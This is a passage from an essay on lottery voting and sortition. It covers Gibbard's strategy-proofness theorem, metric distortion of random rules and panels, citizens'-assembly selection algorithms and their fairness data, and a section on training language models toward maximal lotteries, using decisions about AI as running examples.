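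According to the post, Umbers also thinks that without elections, citizens would lose opportunities to take part in politics and to use their freedoms of speech and association, and politicians would lose a reason to find out what voters want. The post's author replies in the comments that these benefits are "essentially symbolic" and do not turn popular wishes into policy. That seems too dismissive, since a politician who fears losing a seat has more than a symbolic reason to listen. But the author reasonably doubts how well elections make politicians listen.

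Some lotteries distribute votes instead of seats. In an enfranchisement lottery, which the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra has examined, officials draw a limited number of voters, train them, and let only them vote. *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery* defends this as an "undefeated option", both against democrats and against epistocrats, who want more knowledgeable people to rule. The people drawn don't hold office or give orders, but everyone else loses the vote, so people who value it as a mark of equal standing have much the same complaint against this lottery as against lottocracy.

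Lottery voting is less vulnerable to the charge. Everyone votes, and with a secret ballot nobody can tell whose ballot decided the outcome. Even the deciding voter knows only that the option they chose won, so they can't give orders, collect favours or expect deference. Saunders's suggestion of public voting would weaken this defence, because people might then be able to identify the deciding voter.

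### Why not toss a coin?

If political equality required only equal chances, an official could toss a coin between the options and nobody would need to vote. Hardly anyone thinks a coin toss is as good as a vote, yet it creates no social hierarchy, expresses no contempt for anyone and gives no citizen more power than another. It also passes Kolodny's test, which applies only when someone has a say. David Estlund raised this problem in 1997 for theories that justify democracy by the fairness of its procedure, and Umbers (2017), in *The Institutions of Democracy*, calls it the "lottery objection".

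Saunders accepts that fairness alone cannot justify democracy. His separate definition of democracy also requires decisions to respond to what people want. A coin toss gives a ban on self-designing AI a 50 per cent chance whether 60 or 99 per cent of voters support it. Lottery voting gives it a 60 or 99 per cent chance respectively, and makes it certain if everyone wants it. Under lottery voting, somebody has also chosen the winning option for a reason, unlike the side on which a coin lands.

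This is a good answer to the coin toss, but it shows only that votes affect the odds. Once an official has drawn a ballot, all the other voters could have chosen differently without changing the result. Jakobi's dissertation uses a stricter standard, Guerrero's definition of responsiveness, under which changes in people's beliefs and preferences must cause outcomes to change in a similar direction. Lottery voting meets this standard over a long series of decisions, where a rise in support from 60 to 70 per cent would produce roughly ten more wins in 100 decisions, but the same rise might not change the result of a single decision.

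Majority rule has the opposite weakness, because a rise in support from 60 to 99 per cent does not change the result, while one vote can reverse it near an even split. Saunders requires only that decisions be "appropriately" responsive, without specifying what counts as appropriate. In a one-off lottery vote, it is hard to see why a 99 per cent majority that lost should be content that its votes had improved its odds.

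The decision of a randomly drawn panel responds to its members' votes, but nobody else votes. Other people can write to the panel or speak at any hearings it holds, but otherwise their wishes affect the decision only if the members happen to share them. So by Saunders's definition, whether government by panel is democratic depends largely on how well the panel resembles the rest of the population.

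### Speaking for other people

The political theorist Peter Stone has pointed out that elected representatives can claim to represent people because voters chose them, while members of a randomly selected body can only make that claim because, as a group, they are indistinguishable from the public. He observes that a single random citizen could hardly claim to represent anybody.

An opinion poll works in the same way. *The Blind Break and the Invisible Hand, Part 2* (2013), another post on Equality by Lot, notes that one respondent's views are of no interest in themselves, because a poll is meant to measure how common each view is. The post says the term "statistical representatives" exists only in the plural.

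Larger random panels tend to reflect public opinion more closely. If 40 per cent of a population favours releasing a new AI system, about 95 per cent of purely random panels of 1,000 will contain between 37 and 43 per cent who favour it. For panels of 100, the range is roughly 30 to 50 per cent. A sample of one always misrepresents a divided public, because a single person is either for or against release.

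Stone's point therefore applies differently to panels and lottery voting. A reasonably large panel can defend its decision on the grounds that its members resemble the rest of the population. Lottery voting, in which the voter whose ballot is drawn does not claim to act for anyone else, has to rely on the fairness of the draw and on the fact that everyone's vote affected the odds.

The separation is less sharp when there are many draws. A legislature that fills each seat by lottery voting, as Amar imagined, would resemble the electorate as a whole. Similarly, no single ballot represented the public in the permanent-minority case, but over the 100 decisions each side won about as often as its share of the voters would suggest. A single irreversible decision has no other draws to balance its result.

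A panel's claim to speak for the public belongs to the whole group, so a member who chairs the discussion or drafts the report has no special standing to speak for the public alone. Members who have spent weeks questioning experts may also no longer think like the people they resembled on the first day. They can still say that others would probably have reached the same conclusions with the same time and evidence, but people outside the panel have to take that on trust.

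## What theorems show about deciding by one random vote or a random panel

Under lottery voting, nobody can gain by lying about what they want. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that very few other rules have this property. His proof covers every rule in which voters rank the options and the ballots determine each option's probability of winning, including ordinary rules that leave nothing to chance.

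### Gibbard's theorem

The version that matters most here, which Gibbard credits to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein, has four conditions:

- Every voter ranks all the options, without ties.
- There are at least three options.
- Whatever the other ballots contain, no voter can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking.
- An option never wins if there is another option that every voter ranks above it.

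Any rule that meets these conditions is a lottery over dictators. Each voter has a fixed probability of being picked, and the picked voter's first choice wins, so lower rankings have no effect. The probabilities can be unequal, such as 90 per cent for one voter and 10 per cent shared among the others. But as *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) notes, lottery voting is the only such rule that also treats all voters alike, because that requires equal probabilities.

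Lottery voting gives voters no reason to misstate their favourite option. Suppose a voter wants a ban on AI systems that design their own successors, would accept their release under supervision, and dreads unsupervised release. In an election where the option with the most votes wins, she might vote for supervised release if the ban looked hopeless. Under lottery voting, her ballot counts only if an official draws it, and then it decides the outcome. Naming anything other than her favourite can only get her something she likes less, so she doesn't need to guess how others will vote.

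Gibbard describes another honest procedure, in which officials draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. The last condition rules this out because everyone may rank both drawn options below a third. His main theorem drops that condition and shows that every honest rule is a mixture of rules that depend on a single voter's ballot and rules that allow only two possible outcomes.

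When there are only two options to begin with, no voter can gain by lying under ordinary majority voting either, so lottery voting has no advantage in honesty over a referendum on a yes-or-no question about AI. It has that advantage only when there are three or more options. Even then, the theorem covers only what voters write on their ballots, and somebody can still gain by persuading other people or by choosing which options appear.

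Gibbard saw his theorem as bad news. He listed drawing a ballot from a hat among his "unattractive" examples, and called all the rules that give voters no reason to misstate their preferences "grossly defective" ways for a community to decide. Supporters can cite the theorem in favour of lottery voting, but they need to answer his objection.

### The lost compromise

Suppose three groups of equal size disagree about AI. One wants a ban, one wants free release, and one wants a state monopoly. Each group values its favourite at 1 and the other groups' favourites at 0. A fourth option, licensed release under supervision, is worth 0.8 to everyone.

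Under lottery voting, voters name their favourites, and each favourite has a one in three chance of winning, so everyone's expected value is 1/3. Licensing would give everyone 0.8, but it never wins because it is nobody's first choice. A voter who named it would lose 0.2 if an official drew her ballot, while the other two groups would gain. Everyone would be much better off if all voters named licensing, but no voter gains by doing so alone.

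Suppose four of five voters share a favourite and one vote is drawn at random. The four have an 80 per cent chance of getting their favourite, and the fifth has a 20 per cent chance of getting theirs. If each voter values their own favourite at 1 and the other side's at 0, and a compromise is worth 0.9 to each of the four and 0.3 to the fifth, all five would rather have the compromise for certain. Gibbard used an example of this kind to prove that, with three or more options, a rule must make the same person dictator every time if it always avoids lotteries that everyone would swap for something better and never gives voters a reason to misstate their preferences.

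A rule that treats people equally must therefore either sometimes give voters a reason to vote dishonestly or miss some compromises. Under Heitzig and Simmons's compromise rules, voters sometimes have such a reason. Gibbard's proof covers only ranked ballots, so it does not strictly apply to these rules, which ask voters for different information. But he cites a related result by the economist Richard Zeckhauser that is not limited to rankings.

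Ranked ballots would be enough to find the compromise in the example. Everyone ranks licensing second, so two-thirds of the voters prefer it to any one group's favourite, and it wins every head-to-head majority vote. But rankings do not show how much people care. They would be the same if licensing were worth only 0.2 to everyone, in which case the draw, worth 1/3, would be better.

### One draw or many

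If 1 per cent of voters support an extreme option, it has a 1 per cent chance of winning any single draw. Over 100 independent draws, it has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of winning at least once. The chance passes one half at the 69th draw. Saunders suggests excluding options with less than 10 per cent of the vote, which would rule this one out. An option with exactly 10 per cent would still have a 65 per cent chance of winning at least one of ten draws.

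How much this matters depends on whether the next draw can undo the last one. If each draw sets policy for a year, a group with 1 per cent support sets policy in one year out of 100 on average, and the damage may be modest. Over 100 draws, the group has a 37 per cent chance of never winning and a 26 per cent chance of winning more than once. Over 10,000 draws, it has a 95 per cent chance of winning between about 80 and 120 times, close to its proportional share of 100. Large groups get close to their share in far fewer draws, as the example of the permanent minority over 100 decisions showed.

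Releasing an AI system that nobody can withdraw is different, because its supporters need to win only once. The risk in each draw therefore depends on the total support for all such irreversible options. If five groups, each with 1 per cent of the voters, want different irreversible steps, a single draw has a 5 per cent chance of selecting one of them.

This seems a strong reason not to use lottery voting for irreversible decisions about AI. It could still suit frequent decisions that are easy to reverse, such as which public project gets this year's computing time.

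### From one ballot to a large panel

Officials could draw several ballots and go with the majority. This is equivalent to having a panel chosen by lot vote without deliberating. The table gives the chance that an option wins a majority on panels of different sizes, assuming everyone has the same chance of a seat and the population is very large.

| Panel size | Each member's share of control | Option with 1% support | Option with 45% support | Option with 49% support |
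|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all of it | 1% | 45% | 49% |
| 11 | 1/11 | about 4 in 10 billion | 37% | 47% |
| 101 | 1/101 | practically zero | 16% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 1/1,001 | practically zero | 0.07% | 26% |

As a random panel grows, its decision becomes more likely to match the result of a referendum, and each member's share of control shrinks. A large minority eventually has almost no chance of winning, but if the population is split very closely, the outcome is uncertain even with 1,001 members.

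A panel of 11 almost eliminates the risk from a 1 per cent fringe and still gives a 45 per cent minority a good chance of winning, so a very small panel is better than a single ballot if the aim is to let large minorities win sometimes but not tiny groups. It protects less well against medium-sized groups. An option with 20 per cent support wins on a panel of 11 about 1.2 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the 1 per cent fringe wins with a single ballot.

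When a question has a correct answer, a larger panel is more likely to choose it, provided that members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that Saunders mentions. If each member has a 55 per cent chance of being right, a majority of a 101-member panel is right 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of a 1,001-member panel more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each member has only a 45 per cent chance, because most people share the same mistake about a technology, the larger panel is almost certain to be wrong.

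A panel that chooses among three or more options also loses the protection against lying, because Gibbard's theorem applies to whatever rule its members use to combine their rankings.

### How far the result can fall short of the best

Rankings do not show how much people care, so a rule that uses only rankings will sometimes pick a poor option. Computer scientists measure the possible loss with a model in which voters and options are points in a space, and voters prefer options that are closer to them. The best option has the lowest average distance from the voters. A rule's metric distortion is the highest possible ratio of the average distance for the option it picks to that for the best option, across all arrangements of points that fit the ballots. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If the rule uses chance, the ratio uses the expected average distance over all possible draws.

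*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) gives a simple example with two voters and two options. Applied to AI, the options could be 0 (no rules) and 10 (a total ban) on a scale of strictness. If one voter stands at 0 and the other at 5, leaning very slightly towards 10, the voters' average distance is 2.5 from option 0 and 7.5 from option 10. But the ballots would be the same if one voter stood at 10 and the other at 5, leaning slightly towards 0, and then the distances would be reversed. Any rule without chance must pick the same option in both cases, so its result can be three times as far from the voters, on average, as the best option. A coin toss has an expected average distance of 5 in both cases, which is only twice that of the best option.

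No deterministic voting rule can guarantee a distortion below 3, and the best ones achieve 3. *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026) credits Anshelevich and Postl with showing that drawing one ballot at random has a distortion of 3 − 2/n with n voters, which is just under 3 for 8 billion voters. So drawing one ballot and ignoring all the others has as good a worst-case guarantee as the best deterministic rule that reads every ranking in full.

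The guarantee covers only the expected cost, so a fringe option can still win and be far worse than the best one. Suppose 99 voters stand at 0 on the same scale, and one stands at 5 and slightly prefers 10. The average cost is 0.05 for option 0 and 9.95 for option 10. Lottery voting picks option 10 one time in 100, so its expected cost is 0.149, or 2.98 times the best, which is exactly 3 − 2/100. But when it picks option 10, the result is 199 times as costly as the best option.

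Mathematicians have since found rules with better guarantees. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) presented the first rule with a distortion below 3, guaranteeing less than 2.753. In 2026, two researchers working separately reached 2.5, and Shah then reached 2.1441. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, lowered it to 2.1248, very close to the known limit of about 2.1126 for any rule. They also recount an earlier proof that no rule can get below 3 if it always picks some voter's first choice. The better rules must therefore use voters' lower rankings too, and sometimes pick a compromise candidate whom no voter ranks first.

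The latest results are technical. Shah obtained his proofs with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol and verified them himself. The analysis behind the 2.1248 result took its main ideas from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and used computer verification. The rules are also much harder to explain to voters than drawing a ballot from a hat. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a rule that makes a short list from the ballots without using chance, then draws the winner from the list with equal odds. The rule's guarantee is only slightly better than 3.

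### The distortion of a random panel

*Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) applies the same measure to sortition. In its model, a panel picks the option with the lowest total distance from its own members. If all n people in the population have an equal chance of getting one of k seats, the expected distortion is at most 3 − 2k/n, which matches the figure for lottery voting when k is 1. A panel chosen without randomness can have a distortion close to 5 unless it includes a large part of the population. On this measure, a single random ballot has a better guarantee than any panel chosen without randomness that includes less than a quarter of the population.

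For a panel of 1,000 drawn from 8 billion people, the worst-case distortion of 3 − 2k/n is still almost 3. But this worst case requires a vast number of options, including one tailored to every possible panel. With m options, a purely random panel with on the order of ln(m/ε)/ε² members can achieve an expected distortion of 1 + ε, for any small ε. This size does not depend on the population, so a panel for the whole world need not be larger than one for a small country.

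With two options, the proof requires a panel of just under 10,000 members to guarantee an expected cost within 10 per cent of the best, and about 320 to get within 50 per cent. Smaller panels may do as well, since these sizes cover the worst possible arrangement of opinions. In tests on survey data from Austria and the United States, the average distortion fell quickly towards 1 as panels grew to 40 members. However, the tests used traits such as sex and education to measure how close people were, and people who share those traits can still disagree about AI.

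Equal chances alone do not produce such good results, because a good panel also depends on which people can be selected together. Caragiannis and colleagues describe a population split evenly between two camps, and a panel with seats for half the population. An organiser tosses a coin to decide which camp fills all the seats. Everyone has a 50 per cent chance of a seat, but every possible panel is one-sided, and the distortion is close to 2.

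A random draw can produce a one-sided panel by bad luck. If 100 people out of 8 billion want one option and everyone else wants another, there is a minute chance that those 100 people make up the entire panel. The total distance between people's preferences and the panel's choice would then be about 80 million times as large as under the best option. An algorithm called Fair Greedy Capture prevents this. To choose a panel of k from n people, it repeatedly finds a group of about n/k people who are close to one another, draws one of them at random, and sets the rest of the group aside. Everyone still has a k/n chance of a seat, and with a panel of three or more, the total distance is never more than 127 times as large as under the best option. The guarantee is weak, but it does not get worse as the population grows.

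The algorithm requires data on people's positions, but organisers usually know only traits such as age and education. A purely random draw needs no such information. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in its version of the model, the chance that a randomly drawn panel chooses a point far from the best one falls exponentially with the panel's size.

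All these guarantees rely on distances. If two options are far apart, nobody can be close to both, which limits how much one voter can gain or lose compared with another. Shah notes that in a more general model, where each person's utilities only have to add up to 1, even the best randomized rule has a distortion that grows with the square root of the number of options.

### Maximal lotteries and training AI

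Several of the better rules build on maximal lotteries, which the mathematician Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965. A maximal lottery comes from a game in which two players each secretly pick an option. A randomly drawn voter then says which of the two she prefers, and the player who picked it wins. If one option would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote, both players should always pick it. Otherwise, their best strategy is to pick at random with certain probabilities, and these probabilities are the maximal lottery.

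In the compromise example, the maximal lottery picks licensed release every time. If Ana prefers red to blue to green, Bob prefers green to red to blue, and Carla prefers blue to green to red, each colour beats one of the others and loses to the other, so the maximal lottery gives each a one-in-three chance.

But a maximal lottery does not give people an equal chance of deciding. If 60 per cent of voters oppose releasing an AI system and 40 per cent support it, the supporters have no chance of winning, just as in a referendum, so a permanent minority would gain nothing from a maximal lottery.

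Voters can also gain by lying under this method, as Gibbard's theorem implies. Suppose each of the three groups in the compromise example consists of one voter, and licensing is worth only 0.2 to each of them. If they all rank the options honestly, licensing still wins. But if the voter who favours the ban ranks licensing last, it loses to two of the other options. Depending on how the voters rank their less preferred options, the result can then be an equal draw between the three favourites, which raises her expected value from 0.2 to 1/3.

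*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes using maximal lotteries to train AI systems. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people which of two responses is better, fit a reward model that predicts these choices, then train the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward. Earlier research found that standard RLHF in effect works like a Borda count, which gives an option a point for every other option that a voter ranks below it.

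The problem appears when, for example, two of five people prefer red to green to blue and three prefer blue to red to green. Red gets 7 points, blue gets 6 and green gets 2, so standard training favours red. Without green, which nobody ranks first, blue would win by 3 to 2. A maximal lottery picks blue whether or not green is available. Lottery voting would give blue a 60 per cent chance and red a 40 per cent chance.

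Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, an existing family of training methods, approximates a maximal lottery. These methods search for a model whose responses people would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model. In controlled experiments, models trained this way followed majority preferences more reliably than models trained with standard RLHF, and handled circular preferences like those of Ana, Bob and Carla better.

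Training towards a maximal lottery improves on the Borda count if the goal is to follow the majority. But a chatbot answers the same kind of question millions of times, and this training would make it give a 3 to 2 majority's answer every time. Lottery voting would give each view roughly its proportional share of the answers.

If the people comparing responses are unlike the rest of the population, a better rule for combining their answers will also not correct that. Sortition could help with this problem. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) mentions work by Sana, Wu and Wells, who trained language models on preference data weighted by sortition so that the models would reflect a demographically representative group.

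### Adding deliberation

In nearly all of these models, people have fixed preferences over a fixed list of options, whereas citizens' assemblies exist largely to change both the preferences and the options. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) says that a mathematical account of deliberation would have to cover, among other things, how people change their opinions and how they search through large numbers of possible proposals. Deliberation can support an ordinary vote, as in Oregon, where small panels study a ballot measure and write a statement explaining it to voters before the vote. More often, assemblies handle questions that can't be reduced to a single vote.

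Some models include a simple form of deliberation. In *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025), a small group discusses the options and agrees on a joint ranking based on the members' total distance from each option. On the scale of strictness, a voter at 0 and a voter at 5 who leans slightly towards 10 would jointly rank 0 above 10, because the second voter, who has only a weak preference, gives way to the first. Discussion reveals how strongly people prefer an option, which separate ballots don't show. But if groups of a fixed size report only their preferred option instead of a ranking, the distortion can still be as high as 3. *Deliberation via Matching* (2025) also aims to reveal strength of preference, using conversations between pairs of voters.

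This is a narrow idea of persuasion, since nobody learns a new fact or thinks of a new option. It also assumes that discussion goes well. Brustle and colleagues criticise the assumption that a panel always finds the option that is best for its members on average, because members may run out of time or argue strategically, and that option may be unfair to some of them. They show that if a large enough random panel divides a budget in a way that is within a certain factor of the best result for its own members, the result for the whole population will be within about the same factor of the best.

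The standard for a good panel comes from the political scientist James Fishkin, who holds that its decision should approximate what the whole population would decide if everyone deliberated. The theorems can show how closely a random panel matches the population when it first meets. Who accepts the invitation, what evidence the members hear and how they discuss it then determine whether they change their minds as other people would.

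## Selection data on how equal the chances of being picked are

Typically, only 2 to 5 per cent of people invited to join a citizens' assembly accept, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). The people who accept differ from those who refuse. Graduates, for example, tend to volunteer more often than other people.

Organisers therefore hold two lotteries, one for invitations and one for seats. The people who accept an invitation form the pool and report traits such as their age and education. A computer program called a selection algorithm then draws the panel from the pool. Every panel it can draw must meet the quotas, which might require between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40.

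### Equal chances for whom?

Suppose half the adults in a region have degrees. Organisers invite 5,000 people with degrees and 5,000 without, and 300 graduates and 100 non-graduates volunteer. The quotas give each group 50 of the 100 seats. A graduate who volunteers then has a 1 in 6 chance of a seat, and a non-graduate who volunteers has a 1 in 2 chance. But among everyone invited, both groups have the same average chance, 50 in 5,000, or 1 per cent.

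Without quotas, every volunteer would have a 1 in 4 chance of being picked, and the panel would have about 75 graduates. The average chance would rise to 1.5 per cent for invited graduates and fall to 0.5 per cent for invited non-graduates. Organisers can equalise the chances of the volunteers or the average chances of the two groups they invited, but not both.

The same conflict arises in any skewed pool. If all volunteers have the same chance of being picked, each group's expected share of the seats equals its share of the pool. Exactly equal chances are therefore possible only if the quotas are loose enough to allow a panel that resembles the pool.

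Individual chances also vary widely around the 1 per cent average. The quota improves the odds only for the 100 invited non-graduates who volunteered. The other 4,900 had no chance of a seat, some because they didn't want one and others probably because they couldn't get time off work.

### Volunteers with almost no chance

For years, organisers used algorithms that filled the panel one person at a time, choosing at random among the volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a problem with the quotas later. These algorithms usually found a panel that met six or seven sets of quotas, which is hard to do, but nobody controlled each volunteer's chance of being picked.

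Flanigan and colleagues compared one of them, which they call LEGACY, with their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, on ten real pools from six organisations in Europe and North America. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, had used LEGACY until then. LEXIMIN assigns probabilities to whole panels before drawing one. It makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on.

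| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (a) | 312 | 35 | 11.2% | at most 0.32% | 6.7% |
| Sortition Foundation (b) | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | at most 0.17% | 4.0% |
| Sortition Foundation (c) | 161 | 44 | 27.3% | at most 0.15% | 8.6% |
| Sortition Foundation (d) | 404 | 40 | 9.9% | at most 0.11% | 4.7% |
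| Sortition Foundation (e) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| of by for* | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% |

In the median pool, LEGACY gave 46 per cent of volunteers a lower chance of being picked than the lowest chance anyone had under LEXIMIN. LEGACY gave the lowest chances to people with many traits that were overrepresented in the pool. The same kinds of people probably volunteer in large numbers each time, so LEGACY may have repeatedly excluded them from assemblies.

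A rough calculation by Flanigan and colleagues suggests that these people's low odds in the second lottery do more than offset a greater willingness to volunteer, unlike the graduates' odds in the example. Under LEGACY, the average chance in the median pool was more than 100 times the lowest. To make up for that, the volunteers with the lowest chance would have to accept invitations 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible when the average person accepts at least 2 per cent of the time.

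Under LEXIMIN, the lowest chance of selection in the median pool was about half the average. A volunteer with that chance would still have an average chance overall if they were about twice as likely as the average person to accept an invitation, which is quite plausible for a graduate. The remaining inequality among volunteers may therefore be compatible with fairly equal chances in the wider population, but testing this would require data on the people who declined.

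By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned LEXIMIN's output into a numbered list of 1,000 possible panels, then picked one by drawing three digits with lottery machines at a live event. Volunteers could check their own chances by counting how many of the panels they were on.

### Lying to get a seat

Organisers usually rely on volunteers to report their own traits, and some traits are impossible to check. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, use numbers based on a real panel to describe a ten-seat assembly on climate policy. Two seats are reserved for people who are less concerned about climate change, who make up 20 per cent of the population but only 4 of the 100 volunteers. If one of the other 96 volunteers answers honestly, she has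 an 8 in 96 chance of a seat, or about 8 per cent. If she claims to be less concerned, she becomes one of five people competing for two seats, and her chance rises to 40 per cent. If she wins, people who are less concerned also lose one of their two seats.

No algorithm can remove this incentive completely, because any algorithm that corrects a skewed pool has to give better odds to the scarcer group. But LEXIMIN can make the problem much worse. Suppose a panel of ten on AI must have five graduates and five non-graduates, and also five people who are worried about AI and five who are not. The pool contains 80 worried graduates, 10 unworried graduates, 10 worried non-graduates and no unworried non-graduates. All five unworried seats must therefore go to unworried graduates. That fills the graduates' quota, so the other five seats go to worried non-graduates, and the 80 worried graduates have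 no chance under any algorithm.

If one of those 80 falsely claims to be an unworried non-graduate, the panel has room for one of the other 79, but only if she is also on it. LEXIMIN is designed to raise the lowest chances, so it always seats her to give each of the others a 1 in 79 chance. By lying, she goes from having no chance of a seat to being guaranteed one. Flanigan and colleagues use a pool with this structure to prove that LEXIMIN can be manipulated this way no matter how many people volunteer.

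An algorithm called MINIMAX makes the highest chance as low as possible, which leaves volunteers much less to gain by lying. But it doesn't control how low chances can fall, and it often leaves some volunteers with no chance at all. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) introduces Goldilocks, an algorithm meant as a compromise. It minimises the sum of two ratios, the highest chance to the average and the average to the lowest. If the average chance is 10 per cent, the highest 40 per cent and the lowest 5 per cent, the sum is 4 + 2 = 6, compared with 2 if all chances were equal.

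In seven of nine real pools of volunteers, the lowest and highest chances of selection under Goldilocks were both within 10 per cent of the best possible. In the hardest pool, its lowest chance was 70 per cent of the best possible, and its highest was 1.38 times the best possible, compared with 3.5 times under LEXIMIN. MINIMAX left at least one volunteer with practically no chance in eight of the nine pools. Goldilocks therefore looks like a better choice than LEXIMIN if organisers expect people to lie, since it reduces the lowest chance only a little.

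### Drawing from every possible panel

Even if every volunteer has an equal chance of a seat, some pairs might have no chance of serving together, because LEXIMIN and Goldilocks usually build a fairly short list of panels and draw from that. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) instead presents MAXENTROPY, an algorithm that gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. The effect is the same as drawing panels from the pool at random until one meets the quotas. Actually doing this would take far too long, so the algorithm uses a shortcut that involves counting the possible panels.

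They tested it on 86 real assembly lotteries, many more than earlier studies used, and it produced a panel within the time limit in 78 of them. The table compares four algorithms on 47 lotteries. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is 0 when all volunteers have the same chance of being picked and approaches 1 when a few volunteers have nearly all of the chance.

| Algorithm | Gini coefficient (average) | Lowest chance (median) | Highest chance (average) |
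|---|---|---|---|
| LEGACY | 0.505 | 0.1% | 87.6% |
| MAXENTROPY | 0.478 | 0.8% | 90.9% |
| Goldilocks | 0.443 | 5.0% | 95.8% |
| LEXIMIN | 0.441 | 5.2% | 97.5% |

Chances are still very unequal under all four. The median of the highest chance was 100 per cent in every case, so in at least half of these lotteries some volunteer was certain or practically certain of a seat. This probably happens when only one or two volunteers have a trait that the quotas require.

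MAXENTROPY does worse than LEXIMIN on equality but better on variety. The researchers also made a version that stays as close as it can to LEXIMIN's individual chances while making the choice of panel as random as possible. In 39 lotteries, this version's panels had about 10 per cent more distinct combinations of traits than LEXIMIN's usual panels. In another test, the researchers hid one set of quotas, such as age, and checked how often a panel still met it. LEXIMIN's short list of possible panels often contained none that did. This matters because no organiser can set a quota for everything that might affect people's views on a subject.

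De Azevedo and Gölz also prove that MAXENTROPY limits the gains from lying as well as any algorithm can, under assumptions like those in the earlier work on misreporting. The guarantees for Goldilocks require that each combination of traits in the pool be shared by more volunteers than the panel has seats. Real pools with many quotas contain few people with identical traits, so I would put more weight on tests with real pools than on these proofs.

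### Members who drop out

Months often pass between the draw and an assembly's first meeting, and some of the volunteers selected withdraw or don't show up. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, compared dropout rates in 3 assemblies in the United States and 22 in Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out more often.

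If 10 per cent of the graduates and 20 per cent of the non-graduates in the earlier example dropped out, 45 graduates and 40 non-graduates would remain. The average chance of serving would be 0.9 per cent for invited graduates and 0.8 per cent for invited non-graduates, even though both groups had the same average chance of being drawn.

Organisers often keep alternates ready, but they have to choose them before they know who will drop out. Assos and colleagues use past data to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, then pick the alternates most likely to restore the quotas. On data from real assemblies, their method kept panels closer to their quotas than the usual methods did and used fewer alternates.

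However, the method ignores equality of chances. When one set of alternates is best, it picks that set every time. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) found that it often gave people a 100 per cent chance of selection. The paper's own algorithm lets organisers set a minimum and a maximum chance for everyone in the pool, and it allows for people dropping out together, such as in bad weather. As the permitted range narrowed, the panels' fit to their quotas worsened at a roughly steady rate. The limits apply to the chance of selection, so people who are more likely to drop out can still have a lower chance of serving.

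### Abizadeh and Lever on equal opportunity

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that even well-run elections cannot give citizens an equal opportunity to hold office. Voters are free to reject a candidate because of her race or sex, or to prefer one who is rich, famous or good-looking, and nobody can hold them to account for it. These preferences don't affect a lottery. Abizadeh would let people decline a seat, and because some groups would decline more often, he would add quotas for traits such as gender, age, class and first language.

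Annabelle Lever, another political theorist, replies that prejudice makes candidates' chances unequal only if it is common and strong enough to change results. She cites evidence that people mostly vote by party and that gender stereotypes play a limited part in American elections. She also thinks Abizadeh's quotas undermine his case for lotteries. He accepts that being free to decline a seat does not reduce a person's opportunity to hold office. If so, groups that decline more often have lost no opportunity, so equal opportunity gives no reason to improve their members' odds. In her view, the quotas replace equal individual chances with proportional results.

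The selection data support Lever on this point. Two people who both want to serve can have very different chances of being picked because of their traits, and even the algorithms designed for equality leave wide gaps. Abizadeh could answer that refusing is not always a free choice, and that quotas bring the average chances of different groups closer together. Quotas do this for groups, but they don't help a cleaner who had to refuse because she couldn't miss a shift; they improve the odds of another non-graduate who could come.

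Lever is less convincing when she plays down refusals as a cause of unrepresentative panels. She argues that random draws are often lopsided anyway, and that equal chances could produce a legislature with few women. In a large body, chance alone is very unlikely to cause such an imbalance, but refusals can easily do so. If half the population are women and nobody refuses, a randomly drawn legislature of 300 has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being less than 40 per cent female. In the climate example, a pool of 100 with no bias in who volunteers would contain four or fewer less-concerned people about 4 times in a million.

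Her argument works better for small groups. A group that makes up 0.5 per cent of the population has a 61 per cent chance of getting no seat on a random panel of 100, even if its members never refuse.

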